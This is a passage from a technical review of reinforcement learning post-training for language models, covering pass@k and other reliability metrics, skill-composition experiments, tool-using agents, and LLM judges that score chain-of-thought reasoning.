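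A narrower and more persuasive version of the objection is that an average over a mixed test can hide a new skill, either because losses elsewhere cancel the gains or because the problems also require other skills that the model lacks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, avoided this problem by tracking separate skills on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and measured the success rate for each tree shape. During reinforcement learning, the model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and went on to solve larger puzzles and tree shapes it had not seen in training. They argue that pass@k alone would not reveal this. The result shows that the model learned something that generalises, but it doesn't rule out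 that the original model could have found the same solutions with more samples.

### Did the tests leave room for a new skill?

If the base model already solves nearly every problem in a test, training can add little to its score. The comparison of six algorithms showed that this explains the flat scores on MATH500 but not those on Omni-MATH.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make a stronger version of this reply. They argue that the training problems must also reward the new skill, since a model that can already solve them gains little reward from learning another way. To test this, they invented 25 functions that transform strings of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, then hid the definitions and trained it with GRPO on nested problems such as f(g(x)).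 They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in nested problems during training.

Reinforcement learning on single-function problems brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more functions stayed near zero. When training included two-function problems, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. The effect on pass@k depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as k grew, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On five-function problems, the lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. The same training can therefore make a model more reliable on easy problems and also help it find answers to some hard problems that it couldn't find before.

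The starting model in this comparison was a Llama model that had just been fine-tuned on single functions, and over half of its errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. Fine-tuning may have taught it to expect only one function, in which case reinforcement learning partly restored a skill that the original model had. A result from rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones, counts against this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model this way on the same two-function problems, it reached only 15% accuracy on two functions, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never passed 2.6% on three.

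The skill also carried over to Countdown. Training on nested strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown.

Other experiments give conflicting results about when models learn to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part depends on the previous answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string functions again, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* used expressions in four unfamiliar algebraic systems.

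| Experiment | Preparation | Problems used for reinforcement learning | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Near 0% on three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Two functions, or one and two | About 30% on three functions |
| *Select and Improve* | Separate skills only | Chains of three to five parts | No improvement |
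| *Select and Improve* | Separate skills and two-part chains | Chains of three to five parts | Large improvement |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | No examples of combinations | Four functions | Below 3% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Supervised examples of combinations | Four functions | From 40% to 50%, and from 48% to 61% on an easier set |
| *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* | General-purpose models | Single operations | 22.6% of problems with no success in 128 attempts reach p ≥ 0.125 |

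Most of these results fit the rule that reinforcement learning can extend a skill that sometimes succeeds, but has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already solve many two-function problems given enough samples. *Select and Improve* trained directly on chains of three to five parts, and without two-part examples its model may have had almost no correct rollouts to learn from. That could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

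The last row looks like an exception, because training on single operations was enough to improve combined problems. These models were probably limited by errors on the single operations. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, its success rate is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Raising each step to 0.7 brings the success rate to 0.17, even though the model has learned nothing about combining steps. In the string experiment, the model failed mainly because it ignored the nesting, so more accurate single steps could not help.

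*OMEGA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark mentioned earlier, reports less encouraging results for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed problems that needed both skills. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them, while training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

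The measured gains in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* are larger than the five-step example suggests. By the rule of three, the problems with no success in 128 attempts started with p below about 0.023, so for more than a fifth of them p rose at least fivefold. After training, their p averaged 0.60, so the model solved many of them fairly reliably. But a model can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve. At p = 0.0024, it has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Some of the gain may also come from learning unfamiliar notation or the required answer format, since rewards started near zero even on single operations and then rose sharply within a 100-step run.

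In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report evidence from a larger sampling budget. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning. The model first got better at single steps, then began merging several valid steps into one and reusing these shortcuts. It solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off, partly because it produced many invalid shortcuts.

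Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when they trained it to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 samples, the trained model found valid shortcut solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. This is good evidence that training can make a solution method findable. But the original model did occasionally produce such solutions, and the researchers describe reinforcement learning as building on weak ingredients that were already there.

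### Would longer training or larger groups change the result?

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs could overtake the base model, but pass@256 fell as their own run continued, so more steps alone are unlikely to help.

Researchers who favour long runs therefore change the training method too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU hours. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. When validation scores stalled or fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent checkpoint and restarted the optimiser, and learning often resumed.

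Pass@1 rose from the starting model's level by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These large gains in reliability show that a plateau can end when the training settings change. But pass@1 can't show whether the starting model would have found the same answers with more samples.

Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model solves. The comparison by Wu and colleagues described earlier weakens that case, because a later ProRL model lost several times as many solvable problems as it gained. Long training can evidently let a model solve some new problems while reducing the total number it solves.

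Larger rollout groups might prevent some of these losses. *BroRL* (2025) divides the change in the probability of correct answers into several terms, one of which comes from answers that the model did not sample. That term can lower the probability of correct answers, but its effect shrinks as the group grows. In a simulation, large enough groups stopped correct answers from losing any probability. This fits the small improvement that Yue and colleagues saw with larger groups. It suggests how a model might keep rare solutions, but is little evidence of whether the model would find solutions it could not reach before.

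### Tool-using agents

A model that can search for information may benefit from more steps within each attempt as well as from more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* measures both effects with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of tool calls. The standard pass@k estimator still applies for a fixed T, and T = 0 gives ordinary pass@k.

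The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a search tool and two kinds of question from HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Comparison questions need two facts that the model can look up in either order. For bridge questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, the model needs the result of one search to write the next. One copy of the model was trained with GRPO on 200 questions, and another was trained to imitate a worked search for each of them. Mathematics problems without search served as a control. The table gives PASS@(k,T) in percent for 100 test problems of each kind, with T = 5 for the search questions.

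| Problems | Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | Base | 42.5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| Comparison | Base | 18.6 | 43.4 | 69.0 | 82.0 |
| | Imitation | 39.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 27.8 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 86.0 |
| Bridge | Base | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77.0 |
| | Imitation | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73.0 |
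| | Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81.0 |

On comparison questions, the trained model's lead over the base model shrinks at large k, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning is in reliability. On bridge questions, the base model is slightly ahead at k = 1, but the trained model is ahead by four points at k = 64, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps.

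The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The four-point lead consists of five questions gained and one lost, and two equally good models would show a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The paper also defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failed attempts can't establish that, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%.

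The comparison with imitation is stronger. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. But the imitation model learned from a single scripted search per question, and its attempts became much more alike, averaging 14.7 different search sequences per bridge question, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. The result may reflect the imitation model's narrow training examples more than any new ability from reinforcement learning.

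The bridge questions also test dependent steps less cleanly than the paper suggests. The paper states that a single search can't answer such a question, however many attempts the model gets. But the base model answered 67 of the 100 questions at least once with only one search. It may have already known some of the facts or reached the second document directly.

The measured scores also sometimes fall as T grows, although the paper proves that a larger T can never lower the score. The base model's pass@1 on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. The proof assumes that an agent leaves spare rounds unused, but a real agent may keep searching when it should answer.

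### What a few worked solutions can add

Cai and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with a curriculum in which a stronger model helps on problems where every rollout tends to fail. To find these problems, they sampled 256 answers per problem from the weaker model with each of three random seeds and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. In each of three rounds, the stronger model wrote solutions to ten problems that usually took more than 32 attempts and ten that the weaker model didn't solve in 256.

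They report full sampling curves for five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. If training only made the models produce answers the base models could already find more often, its advantage should mostly disappear by k = 256. With the curriculum, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models'. Using the lower of the conflicting AIME 2025 figures noted earlier would still give a gain of 9.1 points.

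Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but the effect varied widely between models. It raised the average for Qwen3-8B by 14 points and lowered it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15. Whether RLVR makes more answers findable may therefore depend heavily on the starting model.

Some baseline scores are suspiciously low, however. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500 at k = 1. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a much smaller DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The evaluation may have cut answers off or failed to recognise their format. If so, training could raise pass@256 just by teaching the model to finish in time or format its answer correctly.

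Even if the gains are real, they don't show what RLVR can do on its own. The main experiments compare the curriculum with the base model and ordinary RLVR, but not with a model trained only on the worked solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model can solve, so the two papers are compatible.

### Where the two sides still disagree

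Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In the five bridge questions that only the trained agent solved, the base model had found the right first document but failed to use it for the next search. The paper calls solving them an expansion of ability, but explains that training favoured better strategies among those the base model already had. Yue and colleagues describe much the same process as adding no new reasoning. Similarly, two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether f(g(x)) is a new skill or two old skills used together.

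Researchers also disagree about the facts of which answers become findable. The string and Boolean circuit experiments are strong evidence against any general claim that RLVR can't make hard answers findable. But both used narrow tasks with clearly defined steps, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to show the same effect in areas such as mathematics and programming. The evidence that ordinary RLVR widens the range of findable answers is much weaker on standard mathematics tests, where problems mix many skills and pretraining has covered similar material.

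A more decisive experiment would take difficult mathematics problems that only the trained model solves at k = 256 and give the base model 10,000 or more attempts at each. It would need a generous token limit, a checker that accepts different answer formats, and fresh samples from the trained model to rule out lucky successes. If the base model solved most of these problems with a few hundred more attempts, training would have done little more than reduce the number of attempts needed. If it still failed on most of them while the trained model solved them regularly, it would be hard to argue that RLVR had only made existing answers more frequent.

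## How can growing reliability be measured?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, whether or not it also gives them new abilities. Pass@k does not show most of this improvement, because it barely changes once the success rate p on a problem exceeds about 3/k.

### Why long tasks need high success rates

Suppose a task has 50 steps and any error ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 60.5% of the time. Pass@16 on a single step is nearly 100% in both cases, but on the whole task it rises from 8% to nearly 100%. Pass@16 therefore misses the improvement when researchers test the model on short problems but want to use it for long ones.

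Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a model can manage about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Their experiment shows that a model's chance of getting a step right can fall as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues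 planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not.

The share of error-free runs falls as a task gets longer even if the error rate per step is constant, so a falling share doesn't prove that accuracy is falling. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore measured errors at each step while Qwen3-8B did a 400-step bookkeeping task. The error rate for spotting repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some later repeats referred to much older records. The model also had to number the records, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the model lost count in all 20 runs. Accuracy on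 a step can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text.

Real tasks can depart far from the simple formula. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 checksums through 196 dependent tool calls. Under the formula, 99% accuracy per call would give a 14% success rate. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs gave no answer, but some of these were aborted development runs, so the overall success rate is unclear.

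In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single AIME 2024 problems by 36.6 points but on chained pairs by only 9.1. If the problems in each pair were independent, raising accuracy on single problems from a to b would raise accuracy on pairs by b² − a², which is at least (b − a)², or 13.4 points. Chaining must therefore have made the problems harder in some way beyond requiring two correct answers.

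The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes, which may be where reinforcement learning helps agents most. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed Qwen3-4B and a GRPO-trained version in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of situations in a grid game and 46.8% in a programming task. Those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3% when the researchers had just inserted a mistake. During training on the programming task, the whole-task reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097, so a test of single steps would have missed the improvement. The trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when it had few turns.

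*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines as tasks get longer. Measuring single-step accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole tasks.

### Five measures of reliability

The simplest alternative to pass@k is average accuracy over many rollouts. It estimates pass@1, so a given increase in p raises it by the same amount whether p starts low or high.

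Cover@τ is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least a chosen threshold τ. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse is not true, so Cover@τ can show differences between models that pass@k misses.

Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, where one success in several attempts is not good enough. For a single problem with success probability p, pass^k is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from n attempts with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Pass^k is almost the mirror image of pass@k. With k = 8, a problem contributes less than 0.05 until p reaches 0.69, and less than 0.95 until p reaches 0.994.

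G-Pass@k, introduced in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), is the probability that at least a share τ of k rollouts are correct. Its estimate is

Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

summed over every j from τk, rounded up, to k. Requiring one correct rollout gives pass@k, and requiring all k gives pass^k. The paper used 48 rollouts per problem and k = 16. On LiveMathBench, a collection of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat tied at 11.3% with τ = 0.75, but with τ = 1 they scored 4.5% and 6.0%. A summary version, mG-Pass@k, averages over thresholds above one half. For k = 16, the formula in *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (2025) averages the scores for at least 9, 10 and so on up to 16 correct rollouts.

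Majority voting scores the most frequent final answer. With enough rollouts, the correct answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer. A success rate p of 0.3 may be enough when the wrong answers are scattered, while 0.4 is too low if half the rollouts give the same wrong answer. Some papers instead require more than half the rollouts to be correct, which Dragoi and colleagues treat as equivalent to Cover@0.5. Voting accuracy also levels off early. Even if all the wrong answers are identical, a vote over 65 rollouts is correct about 95% of the time at p = 0.6, so raising p to 0.9 adds at most about five percentage points.

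An agent can also attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. If three independent attempts are each 99% accurate, their majority is 99.97% accurate, which would raise success over 196 steps from 14% to 94%. Pai and Xian used such votes for the arithmetic in one version of their experiment, but not for the model that carried values between calls, and most of the remaining failures came from that model. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share, and Sinha and colleagues found that it helped only slightly.

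### The 100-problem test again

The next table applies these measures to the three checkpoints from the earlier hypothetical test. It omits majority voting because the example doesn't specify how often wrong answers agree.

| Measure | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@16 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Average accuracy | 13.6 | 31.7 | 51.3 |
| Cover@0.2 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Cover@0.5 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
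| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 57.9 |
| Pass^8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 17.3 |

In the second half of training, pass@16 barely moves while most of the other scores rise by 16 points or more. Cover@0.2 has levelled off, though, and Cover@0.5 would stay at 70 even if the model came to solve those 70 problems every time. Average accuracy, Cover@0.8 and pass^8 could still rise.

Average accuracy detects this improvement with the fewest rollouts. It and pass^8 rise by similar amounts in the second half, but with 16 rollouts per problem, the standard error from random sampling at the third checkpoint is about 0.8 points for average accuracy and 2.0 for pass^8. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is also zero for any problem with fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish between such problems.

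Estimating Cover@τ accurately takes many rollouts because problems near the threshold can be misclassified by chance. A problem with p = 0.45 appears to meet a threshold of 0.5 about 44% of the time with 16 rollouts, 25% with 64 and 6% with 256. In the example, estimates of Cover@0.5 from 16 rollouts would average 3.0, 35.1 and 57.9, the same as G-Pass@16, while the true values are 0, 40 and 70.

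Any method needs many samples to establish very high reliability. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a model fails on a problem less than 1% of the time.

### Does the threshold change which method wins?

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five methods and tested it on OMEGA and Reasoning Gym. The OMEGA scores are averages over five tasks, with test problems from outside the training distribution. For Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, they trained on two kinds of algebra and tested on integration. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the probabilities of whole answers instead of individual tokens. KL-Cov limits changes to the tokens most responsible for falling entropy, and Unlikeliness is He and colleagues' extra reward for improbable correct answers. All scores are percentages.

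| Method | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
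| Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO leads at τ = 0.2 but comes third at τ = 0.8, seven points behind PPO. On OMEGA, GSPO moves from fifth to second. The starting model falls from 14.9% to 1.1%, so it solves very few of these problems reliably.

KL-Cov's lead on OMEGA is large at both thresholds. The reordering of the other methods is less certain, because GSPO leads PPO by only 1.7 points at τ = 0.8 and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

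### Similar averages, different reliability

Models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether the model had left the company's records in the right state. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved in all 20 attempts.

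| Model | Pass@1 | At least once | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are one point apart on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and Kimi-K3 only 68. However, Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, compared with 147 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if a checker could pick out a successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra if every attempt took effect immediately. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* interprets a wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a reason to try reinforcement learning, since the model already produces successful attempts that training could make more frequent.

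The last column uses the paper's counts instead of its pass^20 scores, which seem to mix two estimators. For most models, Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so tasks with a few failures still add to the score. This gives Kimi-K3 17.6% instead of 13.4%. But Claude Opus 5's published score equals the share of tasks it solved all 20 times.

Pass^k also magnifies faults in the test itself. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. If such errors affected 1% of attempts, even a perfect agent would solve only 82% of tasks 20 times in a row.

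### Objections to stricter measures

The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary, and Dragoi and colleagues' results show that it can decide which method wins. They also compare whole curves by measuring the area where one method's Cover@τ exceeds another's. This avoids picking a threshold, but a method's average score then depends on which other methods are compared. Verma describes a comparison in which one training method led on validation accuracy at step 40 and another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Verma recommends choosing the metric before seeing the results. The intended use can also suggest a threshold. To finish 50 dependent steps half the time, a model needs a success rate of about 0.986 on each, so even Cover@0.8 is too low a standard for that use.

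A score with a high threshold also rises with sharpening and is unaffected by the loss of rare solutions. In the 100-problem test, losing the ten problems in group C clearly lowers pass@256 but doesn't change Cover@0.2, Cover@0.5 or Cover@0.8. Detecting both kinds of change therefore requires a large-k score as well as a reliability score. Verma interprets a rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@64 as sharpening, and a rise in both as an expansion of what the model can do. But both can rise without such an expansion, because raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on a problem the model could already solve lifts pass@64 from 0.47 to 0.73.

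Strict measures can also make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. In the earlier example of one problem whose success rate rises evenly from 0.05 to 0.85 over 800 steps, Cover@0.5 jumps from 0 to 1 at step 450. Pass^8 stays below 0.05 for nearly 640 steps, then reaches 0.27 by step 800.

On hard tasks, a strict score may not change. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents scored zero on pass^3 for one category of tasks, so the score could not rank those 11.

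Partial credit is one way to keep measuring progress there. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divided each of 396 agent tasks into three to six weighted parts and tested ten open models. On software tasks, the average score was 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes and 0.44 for jobs that take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Such scores can distinguish an agent that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start, but they depend on how the researchers divide the task and weight its parts.

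## Can a metric check the reasoning as well as the answer?

Every measure so far scores a rollout by its final answer, but a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to where a red one was, which is 115/256. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached this answer with wrong counts. The model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true counts are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so the errors cancel. That would be an unlikely coincidence, and the model may have memorised the published answer during pretraining.

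Wen and colleagues argue that solutions like this inflate the pass@k of base models at large k. If so, a base model could catch up with its trained version on pass@k without reasoning as well. Schumann and Riezler (2025) give some support for this in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*. They found that when a model rarely answers a question correctly, the reasoning behind its correct answers is more likely to be unsound. Pass@256 depends heavily on such rare successes. Yue and colleagues did find sound solutions to most of the rarely solved problems they checked by hand, but only a handful of those came from AIME.

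### Counting only approved reasoning

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@k. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second language model, the judge, reads each solution with a correct answer and approves or rejects the reasoning. If d of n rollouts have both a correct answer and approved reasoning, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

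This is the standard pass@k estimator with d in place of c, the number of correct answers. They also track d/c, the share of correct answers with approved reasoning. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and the judge approves one of them. Pass@8 is 0.96, CoT-Pass@8 is 0.50, and d/c is 0.25.

The two new measures don't always rise together. At k = 1, CoT-Pass@k is d/n, the success rate c/n multiplied by the share d/c. CoT-Pass@k can therefore rise just because the model gets more answers right, even if the reasoning behind them is no sounder. Schumann and Riezler observed this after using a variant of GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. All figures are percentages.

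| Test (multiple-choice version) | Correct answers, before → after | Share of these with approved reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9 → 58.9 | 47.0 → 63.7 |
| MATH | 45.1 → 62.5 | 45.7 → 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 → 77.4 | 66.0 → 71.2 |

On MATH, the proportion of all answers that were both correct and approved by the judge rose from about 21% to 29%, but the share of correct answers that were approved barely changed. The judge still rejected the reasoning behind more than half of the correct answers. Each question had four options, so many of those rejected answers were probably guesses.

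Schumann and Riezler then changed the training to give less weight to correct answers on questions where the model might only be guessing. This raised the share on MATH to 50.0%, but pass@4 during training was lower than with the unmodified method. So pass@k can be lower even when the reasoning is sounder.

### A gap that remains at large k

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO, on five mathematics tests. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged every correct solution three times. They reported results under three voting rules, which required at least one, at least two or all three of the judgments to be favorable.

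As Yue and colleagues had found, the base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The other three tests showed little or no gap. The base model could already solve most MATH-500 and AMC23 problems with approved reasoning in a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the DAPO training data contained only math problems with whole-number answers. The evidence for a lasting gap therefore comes from one pair of models and two tests of 30 problems each.

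They also repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement appears. Their run reached a pass@1 of about 44%, below the 50% DAPO's developers reported. They called a training problem easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 rollouts. After 180 steps, success rates on easy problems were clustered near 1. The share of correct answers with approved reasoning was lower and still rising. On AIME 2024, CoT-Pass@k improved noticeably within the first 20 steps.

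If the judge's verdicts are reliable, a model can keep learning to reason after even pass@1 has nearly saturated on its training problems.

### Why training might favour sound reasoning

The reward in this run depended only on the final answer, so Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the reasoning would improve. Let q be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with probability β. The key assumption is that α is greater than β. With large rollout groups, the average GRPO advantages are then

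sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common on average.

Suppose q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Then 26% of rollouts reach the correct answer, 18% with sound reasoning and 8% with unsound reasoning. The average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. If a bias from pretraining often leads to correct answers through unsound reasoning, training may strengthen that bias.

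Even when the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't explain a rising share of approved reasoning among correct answers. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, +1.69 in this example, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Suppose training doubles the probability of both kinds of correct rollout. Then q rises from 0.20 to 0.37, because wrong answers, most of which have unsound reasoning, become rarer. But the share of correct answers with sound reasoning stays at 69%. That share can rise only if something else favours sound solutions. For example, a sound method may work on many training problems and a lucky shortcut on only a few, so updates from other problems strengthen the sound method more.

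### Do judges check the steps?

Taşaltı and colleagues tested the judging step by planting errors in 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models. They made four altered copies of each solution. The first had one number changed in the middle of the reasoning. The second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the right answer. The third had a wrong final answer, and in the fourth, a wrong answer replaced the right one throughout the reasoning as well as at the end. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, assessed every version three times with the original instructions. The table gives the percentage that each judge approved by majority vote.

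| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they rejected fewer when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. Their verdicts seem to depend mainly on whether the answer is right and agrees with the text before it. Such verdicts are little help for CoT-Pass@k, which sends the judge only solutions with correct answers. The original judge also approved 71% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, the easiest error to spot.

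Requiring all three assessments to approve doesn't solve the problem. Under that rule, the original judge passed 36% of the unaltered solutions but 67% of those missing the last quarter of their reasoning. It passed so few unaltered solutions because it often failed to give a clear verdict, which the rule counts as a rejection.

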